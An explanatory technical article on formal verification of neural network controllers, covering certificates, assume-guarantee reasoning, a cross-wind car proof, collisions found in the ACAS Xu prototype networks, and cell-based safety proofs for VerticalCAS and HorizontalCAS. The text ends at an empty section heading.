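# From proofs about neural networks to safety arguments for whole systems

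## What a certificate for a neural network says and how it enters a safety argument

Neural network verification is a branch of formal methods, the part of computer science that proves properties of programs mathematically instead of testing them on examples. A neural network is a function that takes in numbers, such as sensor readings or the pixels of an image, transforms them through layers of simple arithmetic, and outputs numbers, such as a steering correction or a score for each possible label. Training sets the parameters of that arithmetic from data, so nobody writes the rules by hand, and a network can do well on a million test inputs and badly on one that lies between them. More testing reduces the risk of missing such a failure but doesn't eliminate it. Over the past decade, researchers have built tools that can eliminate it for some networks and properties by reasoning about a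 whole region of inputs at once.

Such a proof is about the network alone, but people who build aircraft, cars or drug-dosing devices need a guarantee about the whole machine.

### What goes into a verifier and what comes out

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) defines one instance of a verification query as a network, a property and a time limit. The property consists of a precondition, which describes a region of inputs, and a postcondition on the outputs. The region is often a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input value. A typical query is whether the network gives the same label to every image that can be made from one photograph by changing each pixel by up to 2/255 of its range.

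The tools work by hunting for a failure. In the competition's format the property file describes a counterexample, meaning an input inside the region whose output breaks the postcondition, and the verifier tries to find one. Three things can happen:

- The verifier shows that no counterexample exists. This is a certificate: a proof that the network's output meets the property for every input in the region, which then counts as a certified region.
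- The verifier finds a counterexample and returns it.
- Time runs out, or the tool gives up, and the user has learned nothing about the property.

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A certificate is harder to check because the evidence is a long computation inside the solver, and solvers have bugs. Eight of the thirteen tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a required counterexample. An early prototype had 955 such failures, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, had 1. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 instances in the main track, proving 1,982 and refuting 1,182.

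Many of these networks use a unit called a ReLU, which passes a positive number through and replaces a negative one with zero. Once each unit is fixed as on or off, the network becomes a linear function, which linear programming can check. But n units have up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns, and a *complete* verifier (one that would settle every query given unlimited time) has to avoid visiting them all. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers treat each unit as a logical either-or and split into cases only where they must. Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) gives each unit a variable that can only be 0 or 1 and leaves the search to general optimisation software. Branch-and-bound tools first quickly compute outer limits on what the network can output over the region. If those limits satisfy the postcondition, the property is proved. If not, the tool splits the problem in two, for instance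 by fixing one unit on in one half and off in the other, and bounds each half again. Branch-and-bound tools running on graphics processors did best in 2026, and the winner also uses a mixed-integer formulation for smaller networks. Incomplete tools bound the output without the exhaustive search. They are faster, but when one fails to prove a property, the user cannot tell whether a counterexample exists.

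The condition "given unlimited time" matters in practice because a verifier can time out before it reaches an answer. Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 image queries for one of the competition's benchmarks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. About 5% of the queries timed out, and 14% did for one network, even though the networks had been trained to be easy to certify.

### One evaluation, or the whole run

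All of this concerns what the network does with one input. Suppose a verifier proves that whenever a car's sensor puts it left of centre, the network steers right. That is an open-loop property, meaning a property of a single evaluation of the network. A network can satisfy it and still steer so hard that the car goes off the other side of the road. "The car never leaves the road" is a closed-loop property, meaning a property of the whole system over time. It depends on the car, the road and the physics as well as the network, because the network's outputs change the system's state and so the network's later inputs. Vehicle's *Exporting to Agda*, a tutorial on connecting network verifiers to larger proofs, makes the same point about the example worked below.

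A single query can cover a limited number of steps of the loop. The newest version of the query language, formally defined in *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), allows several applications of the same network in one query, so a user can ask about two steps or ten. But a claim that something never happens covers infinitely many steps. One way towards proving such a claim is reachability analysis, which computes, step by step, a set containing every state the system can reach. The tools that do this for networks and physics together usually stop at a finite horizon, which is rarely more than a few hundred time steps according to *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026).

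The other way is to find an invariant, a set of states that the system never leaves. It is enough to prove that no single step can take the system out of the set, because by induction no number of steps can then do so. Some researchers give this check directly to a network verifier. One family of benchmarks in the 2026 competition combines the controller and the equations of motion into a single network, so the query covers an entire bounded state space. Its nine control tasks have between two and six state variables, whereas a small colour image has thousands of numbers, and nobody has an equation that produces the next image.

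### Contracts, and the rule that joins them

For larger systems, the usual approach is to split the system into components and prove something about each. Each component has a contract, which states what it may assume about its inputs and what it then guarantees about its outputs. In assume-guarantee reasoning, one proves each component's contract and then shows that the contracts together imply that the system is safe. This method is much older than neural network verification. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) proposes it for systems that contain neural networks, because the combined state space of such a system is too large to analyse whole.

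The simplest form of the rule handles two components, M₁ and M₂, and a safety property P. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, write ⟨A, M, P⟩ for the claim that any system which contains M and satisfies the assumption A also satisfies P. The rule is then:

from ⟨A, M₁, P⟩ and ⟨true, M₂, A⟩, conclude ⟨true, M₁ ∥ M₂, P⟩.

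If M₁ is safe whenever A holds, and M₂ makes A hold without any assumptions, then the two are safe when run together.

The 2018 paper illustrates this with automatic braking. The requirement is that when a traffic light is red, the car's velocity falls to zero within three seconds. M₁ is the braking system and the vehicle, and its contract is that when the *label* it receives is "red", the velocity falls to zero within three seconds. M₂ is the network that labels camera images. The remaining assumption, A, is that a red light always gets the label "red". This is difficult to prove because nobody can write "all images of red lights" as a set of inequalities on pixels. A verifier can, however, prove that every image within some distance r of a known image c gets the same label as c. Păsăreanu and colleagues take the network's contract to be the collection of all such statements that have been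 proved, so the braking guarantee covers only the images in those regions.

Often the dependence also runs both ways. A controller behaves well as long as its sensor readings stay in a certain range, and the readings stay in that range only because the controller has been behaving well. This argument is circular as stated, but induction over time makes it valid. If the controller has behaved well up to now, its readings will be in range at the next step, so it will behave well at that step too.

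Daggitt and colleagues turn the idea into a scheme that suits networks. They write the whole system as W(S(N)), where N is the network, S the conventional software around it and W a model of the physical world. Φ is the safety property they want for the system. They look for a specification ψ of the network alone such that two things hold:

ψ(N), and for every function f, if ψ(f) then Φ(W(S(f))).

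A network verifier proves the left-hand part. The right-hand part is about every function that meets ψ, not the actual network in particular. A person can therefore prove it in an interactive theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof the user writes, without loading millions of parameters into a tool that can't handle them. When engineers retrain the network, they rerun the verifier on ψ. If the new network meets ψ, the proof about the system still holds. Both tools need the same statement of ψ, which is written once in a small language called Vehicle.

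The scheme does not include a method for finding ψ. In the next example, a few lines of algebra are enough to find it.

### A car in a cross-wind

Boyer, Green and Moore (1990) posed the problem of proving that a hand-written controller keeps a car on a straight road in a cross-wind, and Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2022), in *Vehicle*, replaced that controller with a neural network. The road is 6 units wide, so the car is on it as long as its sideways position is between −3 and 3. At each time step, the controller takes an imperfect sensor reading of the car's position, along with the previous reading, and returns a change to the car's sideways velocity. The theorem to prove is that the car never leaves the road if the wind speed shifts by at most 1 per step and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25.

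Write w for the wind speed, p for the sideways position, v for the car's own sideways velocity and s for the latest reading. A prime marks the value one step later. With d for the shift in the wind, e′ for the new sensor error and c for the controller, one step of the model is:

w′ = w + d

p′ = p + v + w′

s′ = p′ + e′

v′ = v + c(s′, s)

The order of events is important here. The controller sees s′ only after the car has arrived at p′, so its correction first shows up in the position after that, p″. With d′ for the next shift in the wind, that position is

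p″ = p′ + v′ + w″ = p′ + v + c(s′, s) + w′ + d′.

The controller knows neither v nor w′. But the second line of the model gives v + w′ = p′ − p, which is just how far the car moved in the last step, and two position readings are enough to estimate that. Substituting,

p″ = 2p′ − p + c(s′, s) + d′.

Each true position is a reading minus its error, p′ = s′ − e′ and p = s − e, so

p″ = (c(s′, s) + 2s′ − s) − 2e′ + e + d′.

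The term 2s′ − s is a forecast. It is where the car would end up if it repeated its last movement, judging by the readings. A good controller cancels the forecast, and the contract states how nearly it has to do so:

whenever |s′| ≤ 3.25 and |s| ≤ 3.25, |c(s′, s) + 2s′ − s| < 1.25.

Of the remaining terms, 2e′ is at most 0.5 in size, e at most 0.25 and d′ at most 1. The size of p″ is therefore below 1.25 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 1 = 3, and the car is on the road. Its next reading differs from its position by at most 0.25, so that reading lies within 3.25. The contract assumes exactly this about its inputs, so the same argument applies to the next step.

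Daggitt and colleagues start the induction with the wind speed, position, velocity and reading all at zero. The first shift in the wind then moves the car by at most 1, so the first new reading is at most 1.25, both readings are inside the contract's range, and the induction can proceed. In general, the induction requires a starting state in which |p| ≤ 3, the reading is within 0.25 of p, and |p + v + w| ≤ 2. Together these conditions form an invariant, because the algebra above shows that each step restores them. Starting on the road would not be enough, because a car at the exact centre with a sideways velocity of 5 is off the road after one step, before the controller has had any influence. The 1990 version used whole numbers and no sensor error. Its proof, reproduced in the documentation of the theorem-prover company Imandra, lists thirteen "good" combinations of position and velocity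 that the car never leaves, all of which satisfy |p + v + w| ≤ 2.

For example, suppose that, starting from zero, the wind shifts by 1 and the sensor reads 0.25 too high. The car is then at 1 and the reading is 1.25. The forecast is 2 × 1.25 − 0 = 2.5, so the contract allows any correction between −3.75 and −1.25. If the controller returns −2.5, the car has a velocity of −2.5 against a wind of 1. If the wind then increases by another 1, the car moves to 1 − 2.5 + 2 = 0.5.

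The argument requires B + 3E + D ≤ 3, where B is the bound in the contract, E is the largest sensor error, D is the largest shift in the wind, and 3 is the half-width of the road. Here the sum is 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3, which leaves no margin.

The remaining step is to prove the contract for an actual network. The 2022 network has three layers and more than 20,000 nodes. It receives readings rescaled from the range −4 to 4 onto the range 0 to 1, so the verifier has to work in the rescaled numbers. *Developing programming language support for end-to-end verification of neural AI agents* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2025) gives two queries, one for each way of breaking the contract. Both let the inputs x₀ and x₁ range from 0.09375 to 0.90625, which corresponds to −3.25 to 3.25 before rescaling. The verifier searches for inputs whose output y satisfies 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y ≤ 2.75 in one query and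 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y ≥ 5.25 in the other. If it shows that neither query has a solution, the contract holds whenever both readings are between −3.25 and 3.25.

The task hardly needs a neural network, because the formula c = s − 2s′ cancels the forecast perfectly. Daggitt and colleagues call the size of their network "complete overkill". The example is useful because every step of the argument is easy to see.

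### Four things the argument rests on

The car's guarantee depends on four premises, and a safety argument for any other system built this way has to supply all of them.

The *component proof* is the certificate itself, a proof that this particular network meets its contract on a stated region. For the car, this means the verifier reports that neither query has a solution. The weak point, which Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge, is that the theorem prover does not check the verifier's result, so users have to trust both the verifier and the translation between the tools. A longer-term goal of the competition's organisers is for solvers to output proofs that a separate program could check.

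The *system proof* shows that the system is safe with any function that meets the contract. Its assumptions include the starting conditions and any limits on wind and sensors that the algebra uses. For the car, this proof took about a page. When the network's job is harder to express as a formula, as with the traffic light, writing the contract is already difficult.

*Coverage* means that every input that occurs in operation lies in a certified region. Showing this for the car takes almost no extra work, because the certified region is a square of readings and the system proof itself shows that the readings never leave it. Coverage is rarely this easy to show. In 2023 Păsăreanu and colleagues wrote that verification techniques for networks gave only partial guarantees, which left out much of the input space, and that nobody knew how to get from those to strong guarantees about a whole system.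 The 2018 proposal for the camera was to add guards that detect inputs outside the proven regions during operation and put the car into a safe mode. Such a guard changes what the system guarantees, since a car that often enters safe mode may be safe but of little use.

*Fidelity* means that the models match the world, the sensors and the code that actually runs. The car's world model is crude, since time moves in discrete steps and the controller may change the velocity by any amount at once. Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge that continuous equations would be better. The sensor model is a single number, the largest error, and the proof is sensitive to it. If wear doubles that error to 0.5, the budget comes to 1.25 + 1.5 + 1 = 3.75, well past the edge of the road. A car still on the road can then produce readings of 3.5, for which nobody has proved anything about the network.

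The deployed code can also differ from what was verified. If the software rescales its readings differently from the verified specification, the certificate describes a computation that the car never performs. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024), in *Vehicle*, treat the conversion from real-world units to network inputs as a separate proof obligation, and call the lack of a practical method for it the "embedding gap". Computers also run networks in floating-point numbers, which are rounded, while verifiers often treat the numbers as exact. Roy and colleagues add that ONNX, the standard file format for passing networks to verifiers, has no formal definition of what a network file computes. To judge counterexamples fairly, the competition had to fix one version of the software that runs the networks, and Ladner and colleagues concede that results in borderline cases can still change with numerical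 details.

For the car, rounding is a small but real problem because the budget has no slack. An output that differs from the exact one by a thousandth could carry the car a thousandth past the edge. An engineer can make room for this error by having the verifier prove a bound of 1.24 instead of 1.25. Tightening the bound further, to 1, would allow for wind shifts of up to 1.25 per step. Someone still has to measure how large the wind shifts on a given road actually are.

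## ACAS Xu: local properties proved, collisions found

For the car in a cross-wind, Daggitt and colleagues started from the requirement that the car stay on the road and worked back to what the controller had to do. In work on ACAS Xu, one of the most popular benchmarks in neural network verification, researchers instead started with properties of the networks that looked sensible, and proved most of them. Five years later, two other researchers checked whether aircraft that follow the networks' advice avoid each other, and found that some don't.

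### A 2 GB table and its replacement

All large commercial aircraft have to carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS. ACAS X is a newer family of such systems, and ACAS Xu is the member for unmanned aircraft. It compares the motion of the aircraft that carries it, the *ownship*, with that of another aircraft nearby, the *intruder*, and advises the ownship whether to turn. It has seven inputs:

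- ρ, the distance between the two aircraft
- θ, the direction in which the intruder lies, measured from the ownship's heading
- ψ, the intruder's heading, also measured from the ownship's heading
- v_own, the ownship's speed
- v_int, the intruder's speed
- τ, the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation
- the previous advisory

There are five possible advisories: clear of conflict, a weak turn to the left or right (1.5 degrees per second), and a strong turn to the left or right (3 degrees per second).

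The designers computed the advice in advance by modelling encounters as a process in which the next state depends partly on the action and partly on chance, then scoring every advisory in every state. Julian, Lopez and colleagues report in *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2016) that the resulting table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Thinning it by a factor of 180 still left more than 2 GB, which was a worry for certified aircraft hardware, so they trained a neural network to imitate the table in about a thousandth of the space. The network did better than the table over 1.5 million simulated encounters.

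A later version made each lookup faster by splitting the job among 45 small networks, one for each combination of the five previous advisories and nine values of τ between 0 and 100 seconds. Each network takes the other five inputs, passes them through six hidden layers of 50 ReLU units each, and scores every advisory. The system then issues the advisory with the lowest score. Together the networks need less than 3 MB.

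### Ten properties of single evaluations

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, introduced an SMT solver that extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming, to networks with ReLUs. They tried it on the 45 networks with ten open-loop properties. Property 3 deals with an intruder directly ahead that is flying towards the ownship. Its input region is

1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800 feet, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06 radians, ψ ≥ 3.10 radians, v_own ≥ 980 feet per second, v_int ≥ 960 feet per second,

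and anywhere in that region, "clear of conflict" must not get the best score. Property 5 deals with an intruder that is very near and approaching from the left:

250 ≤ ρ ≤ 400, 0.2 ≤ θ ≤ 0.4, −π ≤ ψ ≤ −π + 0.005, 100 ≤ v_own ≤ 400, 0 ≤ v_int ≤ 400.

Here "strong right" must have the best score. Property 1 covers intruders that are far away and slow (ρ ≥ 55,947.691, v_own ≥ 1,145, v_int ≤ 60) and requires the score for "clear of conflict" to be at most 1,500.

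Property 3 held on all 42 networks Katz and colleagues tested, and property 5 held on the one network they wrote it for. They proved property 1 for 41 networks, which took about 110 hours of computing, and ran out of time on the other four. Property 2, that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the intruder is far away and slow, failed on 35 of 36 networks. Katz and colleagues judged this acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory. Property 8 also failed, at an input where the network disagreed with the table, and the check of property 7 timed out.

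Such queries are now routine. Ladner and colleagues report that three tools settled all 186 queries on these networks in the 2026 competition, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples, under rules that allow at most six hours for the whole set. However, *Reluplex* excludes three networks from property 3, all for encounters with at least 60 seconds until loss of vertical separation. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2022) gives a counterexample to the property on one of them, the network for 80 seconds. The counterexample may be harmless, because aircraft with that much time left may not need to turn yet.

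Nobody derived the ten properties from a requirement that the aircraft stay apart, so it is hard to tell whether violating one is dangerous or whether proving one makes anyone safer. In the region of property 3, for example, the aircraft approach each other at more than 1,900 feet per second and meet in less than a second. Even a strong turn moves the ownship sideways by less than 30 feet in that time. If the aircraft are at the same altitude, they will pass within 500 feet of each other whatever the network advises. Katz and colleagues left it to future work to verify that following the advice "indeed leads to collision avoidance".

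### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove that under assumptions that favour the system. The intruder flies straight at a constant speed. The ownship also keeps its speed, has perfect sensors, and follows each advisory exactly and at once. A new advisory comes every second. Real aircraft have noisy sensors and delayed responses, and real intruders turn. A collision under these assumptions is therefore strong evidence against the system, while a proof of safety under them would only meet a minimum requirement.

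Every encounter begins with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart, just outside the system's range. The ownship flies at 100 to 1,200 feet per second and the intruder at up to 1,200. The event to rule out is a *near mid-air collision*, defined as a horizontal distance below 500 feet when τ is zero.

Their method relies on *state quantization*. Before each run of a network, the software rounds the aircraft's relative position, heading and speeds to a grid. The grid divides the possible states into cells, and all states in a cell give the network the same input, so one run determines the advisory for the whole cell. The method needs no neural network verifier and works for networks of any size or type. Only the network's input is rounded, and the simulated aircraft still move through exact positions.

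The search is a form of reachability analysis that goes backwards in time. Since only relative positions matter, Bak and Tran put the intruder at the origin, flying east, at the moment of collision. They began with a coarse grid of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. On this grid, the collision states fall into 4 position cells, 11 ranges of ownship speed, 12 ranges of intruder speed and 240 ranges of heading. There are also five possibilities for the last advisory and two for the vertical motion: either the aircraft are at the same altitude throughout ("in-plane"), or τ counts down to zero ("out-of-plane"). Multiplying these gives 1,267,200 partitions of the collision states. For each partition, the program does the following:

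1. It computes where the aircraft were one second earlier, given the advisory that the ownship was following. The turn rate is constant during that second, so the motion is a linear map, which the program can invert exactly.
2. It lists the cells that overlap this earlier set and runs the networks on them. It keeps a cell only if a network really gives the advisory in question there. Which network is in charge depends on the advisory before that one, so the program tries all five.
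3. If a cell that it keeps lies entirely beyond 60,760 feet, the program has found a path from a permitted start to a collision, and reports it.
4. If it keeps no cells, nothing leads to this set of states and the branch ends. Otherwise, it goes back another second from the part of the earlier set that lies in the cells it kept.

To see why this is sound, suppose the quantized system has a run that starts at a permitted distance and ends in a collision. The last state of the run is in one of the partitions, because they cover all the collision states. The state one second before is in the set that the program computes by inverting the motion, and the program keeps that state's cell because the network gave that advisory there. The same reasoning applies to each earlier state, back to the start of the run, where the program would have reported a collision path. If it reports none for any partition,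 there is no such run.

Any path the search finds is a real path of the quantized system, but the original networks receive unrounded inputs and might act differently. Bak and Tran therefore replay each starting state without rounding and, if the aircraft miss each other, halve one of the grid sizes and search again.

### The collisions

Proof attempts for the full range of speeds failed, usually within a minute, and the first starting states they produced also led to near collisions on the original networks. In one case, the intruder approaches at 1,113 feet per second and the ownship flies at 140. The system commands a turn as soon as the intruder is in range, but the ownship is too slow to get out of the way. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might fix this case.

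They found another case, a tail chase, particularly concerning. The ownship flies at 114 feet per second, and the intruder comes from far behind at 1,100 feet per second, at the same altitude. The ownship is already clear of the intruder's path and moving away from it. If both flew straight, they would pass more than 4,000 feet apart, by a short calculation from the starting state. Instead, when the intruder is about 54,500 feet away, the system orders a right turn. It keeps the ownship turning for almost a minute, back into the intruder's path, until the aircraft are 253 feet apart.

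No state in this run is in the input region of any of the ten properties. The ownship is too slow for properties 1 to 4, the intruder is too fast for properties 5 and 9, and the aircraft's relative heading is never close to the one in property 6. Properties 7, 8 and 10 are about networks that the run doesn't use. So all ten properties could hold and the collision would still happen.

ACAS Xu lacks one of the four premises that the car's guarantee needed, the system proof. Katz and colleagues had certificates for individual networks, but nobody had shown that networks with these properties always keep the aircraft apart, and the tail chase shows that they don't. Faster verifiers can't fix this, because the aircraft in the tail chase still collide even though the 2026 tools settle all the open-loop queries.

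A third collision suggests a fault in how the software represents the encounter. The intruder is slow this time, at 390 feet per second, and the run lasts 159 seconds. Shortly before the end, the intruder's direction θ passes directly behind the ownship, where its value jumps from −π to π. The advisory switches from weak left to strong right as this happens, and Bak and Tran think the jump probably caused the collision. The directions before and after the jump are almost the same, but their values are at opposite ends of the network's input range, so a small box around either value doesn't contain the other.

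### A proof for fast aircraft, and its edge

In many of the collisions, a fast intruder caught up with a slow ownship. Bak and Tran therefore repeated the search with the ownship's speed limited to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, on a finer grid with steps of 250 feet in position and 50 feet per second in speed. This search found no path to a collision. It checked 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors.

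The result did not extend much further. For ownship speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, the quantized system was unsafe, and refining the grid revealed a collision on the original networks at 964.1 feet per second. In this out-of-plane case, τ starts at 75 seconds and the aircraft end up 498.5 feet apart, just under the 500-foot limit for a near collision.

It may also depend on the sixth of the nine values of τ, which Katz and colleagues list as 40 seconds and Bak and Tran list as 50. This value determines which network is used during parts of the run. The disagreement doesn't affect the tail chase or the other in-plane collisions, because τ is zero throughout.

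The positive result is a proof about the quantized system, and the original networks may give a different advisory somewhere inside a cell. Engineers could make the proof apply by building the rounding into the aircraft's software, and Bak and Tran suggest that this design could be attractive for certification. Bak and Tran also check for collisions only once per second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,200 feet per second each can cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in less than half a second, so a near collision could begin and end between two checks. They note that enlarging the set of collision states could extend the analysis to continuous time.

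### What random simulation would have found

The designers had relied on simulation, so Bak and Tran compared their search with simulation. They drew starting states at random from the whole operating range and kept the same favourable assumptions. They ran 100 in-plane batches and 100 out-of-plane batches, each with 1.5 million encounters, the number used in the earlier evaluations.

| | In-plane | Out-of-plane |
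|---|---|---|
| Average number of unsafe paths per batch | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Fastest ownship in any simulated collision (ft/s) | 452.3 | 343.0 |
| Fastest ownship in a collision found by backward search (ft/s) | 881.6 | 964.1 |

The out-of-plane average amounts to about seven collisions in 150 million encounters, so more than 90 of the 100 batches had no collisions. An engineer who ran only one of those batches would probably have concluded that out-of-plane encounters were safe.

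Bak and Tran treated every combination of speeds and angles as equally likely, so these figures do not estimate risk in real airspace. The designers ran simulations based on models of actual encounters and compared the number of near collisions with and without the system. That is a reasonable way to decide whether a system is worth having, but a system can do well on it by preventing many collisions while causing a few new ones, such as the tail chase that ACAS Xu causes.

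### The prototype and the certified tables

The 45 networks were an early research prototype, and the collisions are not evidence that the fielded system fails. The standards ED-275 in Europe and DO-386 in the United States now define ACAS Xu. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) describes the operational system as relying on certified lookup tables.

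They compared five of the 45 networks with those tables. The networks match the tables on 92% to 99% of states where the advisory is "clear of conflict", but on only 57% to 70% of states where it is a turn. Julian and colleagues had reported 90% to 94% agreement on turns between their original single network and its own table. Part of the difference may come from the tables. The 2016 table had 120 million states in total, while the certified system has five tables of nearly 90 million each, so the networks were probably trained on a different version.

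Boniol and colleagues also checked the ten properties on the certified tables, and several fail. For example, property 5 fails when the previous advisory was a turn to the right, and property 7 fails when it was a weak turn in either direction. These failures are consistent with the 2017 results, because Katz and colleagues tested those two properties only for a previous advisory of "clear of conflict", where the tables satisfy them. But the failures make it harder to treat the properties as requirements for a collision-avoidance system. Boniol and colleagues ask whether the tables or the higher-level properties should count as the correct specification.

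This comparison and the 2026 competition both concern single evaluations and don't follow an encounter over time. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) add in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that *Reluplex* needs so much computation that in practice it can only check limited local regions, so it can't establish that a network agrees with the table everywhere. Their approach stores the correct table entry wherever the network gets it wrong.

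Boniol and colleagues use binary decision diagrams instead of a network to reproduce the tables' decisions exactly. The diagrams store repeated parts of a table only once, and those for all five tables take about 12 MB. This weakens the original case for using networks to save memory, although the diagrams leave out the scores that the system needs when there is more than one intruder. Because the copy is exact, it also reproduces any advice in the tables that leads to a collision.

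## Verifying every cell of a small operating domain

Bak and Tran ran the networks at a single rounded point per cell, so their proof for fast aircraft applies only to software that rounds in the same way. Three years earlier, in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019), Julian and Kochenderfer divided the operating domain into small boxes and used a verifier to work out which advisories a network could give anywhere in each box. They combined the results with a model of how aircraft move and followed every possible encounter forward in time. When this works, the proof covers the networks with unrounded inputs.

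### VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS

Some of the ACAS X systems were not public, so Julian and Kochenderfer built two simpler ones, again using small networks that approximate a table of scores.

VerticalCAS tells the ownship to climb or descend. Its inputs are the intruder's altitude relative to the ownship, the vertical rates of both aircraft, the previous advisory, and τ, which here is the time until the aircraft lose *horizontal* separation. The nine advisories range from "do not climb" to a climb of at least 2,500 feet per minute. Nine networks, one for each previous advisory, replace the 1.22 GB table with 103 KB and pick the same advisory as the table 94.9% of the time. The proof assumes the intruder flies level, which removes its vertical rate and leaves each network with three inputs. A near mid-air collision means the aircraft are less than 100 feet apart vertically and less than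 500 feet apart horizontally.

HorizontalCAS gives the same five turn advisories as ACAS Xu. It fixes the ownship's speed at 200 feet per second and the intruder's at 185, so each of its 40 networks has three inputs, two for the intruder's position and one for its heading. The networks agree with their table 97.9% of the time.

### From one cell to the next

The method has five steps:

1. Divide the operating domain into cells. For every cell, network and advisory, a verifier called ReluVal determines whether that network could give that advisory anywhere in the cell.
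2. Mark the cells where an encounter can begin as reachable. For VerticalCAS, these are all the cells where τ has its largest value, 40 seconds.
3. For each reachable cell and each advisory possible there, compute a region that contains every state the aircraft could be in one second later. Every cell that overlaps this region is reachable at the next step.
4. Add the cells at the edge of the domain, because an intruder may appear there at any time.
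5. Repeat steps 3 and 4. If a collision cell becomes reachable, the proof attempt has failed. If the reachable cells are the same as one step before, and no collision cell is among them, the system is safe for all time.

Once τ reaches zero, the next set of reachable cells depends only on the current set, so if the set is unchanged after one step, it is invariant. The set could instead cycle through several patterns without settling, but it settled in all of Julian and Kochenderfer's collision-avoidance experiments.

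For VerticalCAS, step 3 is simple enough to do by hand. Write h for the intruder's height above the ownship in feet, v for the ownship's vertical rate in feet per second, and a for its acceleration. After one second,

h′ = h − v − a/2 and v′ = v + a.

Suppose the only possible advisory in a cell where h is between 200 and 210 and v is between 0 and 2 is a descent with a = −12.2. Then h′ is between 204.1 and 216.1, and v′ is between −12.2 and −10.2. If the nearby cells are the same size, this region overlaps four of them, and the program marks the whole of all four as reachable. From then on, it treats an intruder only 200 feet above the ownship as possible, although the true minimum is 204.1 feet.

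Such losses add up from step to step. The program also treats any advisory possible somewhere in a cell as possible everywhere in it. Both simplifications are conservative, so a proof is valid, but a reachable collision cell does not show that aircraft can collide. Smaller cells reduce the losses but require more queries.

### What the proofs allow for

For VerticalCAS, Julian and Kochenderfer divided relative altitude into 380 segments, vertical rate into 43 and τ into 40, which gives 653,600 cells. The cells cover intruders within 3,000 feet of the ownship's altitude and vertical rates up to 2,500 feet per minute, and are smallest where the aircraft are close in altitude. The 52.5 million ReluVal queries took 5.54 CPU-hours.

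The proof also requires limits on how the pilot responds. The model behind the score table assigns extreme accelerations a low probability, but a proof must cover every possible acceleration. Julian and Kochenderfer therefore started with narrow limits and widened them by an amount δ in each direction until the proof failed. At δ = 0, a pilot told to climb accelerates at exactly 12.2 feet per second squared, and one who is clear of conflict keeps acceleration between −3 and 3.

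| δ (ft/s²) | Minimum vertical separation when τ reaches 0 (ft) | Minimum once the set has settled (ft) | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 390 | 530 | yes |
| 2 | 215 | 510 | yes |
| 4 | 113 | 420 | yes |
| 5 | 101 | 420 | yes |
| 6 | 12 | – | no |

At δ = 5, the pilot's climb acceleration can be anywhere from 7.2 to 17.2 feet per second squared, and the proof holds with a margin of one foot. The second column of distances matters because an intruder may fly alongside the ownship after τ reaches zero, and the aircraft have to stay apart vertically for as long as it does. At δ = 0, the set settles 29 seconds after τ reaches zero.

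A slow pilot causes a different problem. With a delay of up to three seconds, the ownship may still be following any of the last three advisories, and collision cells become reachable even at δ = 0. For example, the intruder may be slightly above and the network may advise a descent while the pilot is still climbing on an older advisory. The ownship passes through the intruder's altitude, the network reverses its advice, and the delay can cause the same kind of crossing again. Julian and Kochenderfer added a rule that blocks a second reversal, and the proof then succeeded.

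HorizontalCAS took far more work to verify and tolerates much less deviation from the assumed motion. Its 74.1 million cells combine 360 headings with about 206,000 positions, and the 14.8 billion queries took 227 CPU-hours. If the ownship turns at exactly the advised rate and the intruder flies straight, the aircraft always stay at least 1,046 feet apart. Slightly widening the range of turn rates makes a collision cell reachable. Julian and Kochenderfer then retrained the networks on a table with a lower penalty for alerts, which made them alert more often, and proved the system safe when either aircraft's turn rate deviates by up to 0.2 degrees per second. The model used to compute the table had let the intruder turn at up to 1 degree per second.

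Two other attempts failed. In the first, both aircraft flew at the same speed, and the method could not rule out a collision. Julian and Kochenderfer note that it never can when the intruder is at least as fast and agile as the ownship, because such an intruder can chase the ownship down. In the second, they allowed for position errors of up to 5% of the distance by enlarging each cell before querying the network. ReluVal took about a hundred times longer, and in many of the enlarged cells the network could advise either a strong left or a strong right turn, so the method could not rule out advice that alternated between them until the aircraft met. Julian and Kochenderfer suggest penalising reversals here too, but report no proof with sensor error.

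Coverage is one of the four premises that the car's guarantee needed, and this method supplies it almost automatically because the cells fill the domain. Fidelity is harder to establish. For HorizontalCAS, a proof that allows for an intruder turning at up to 0.2 degrees per second, at one fixed speed, gives little assurance about real traffic.

### How the number of cells grows

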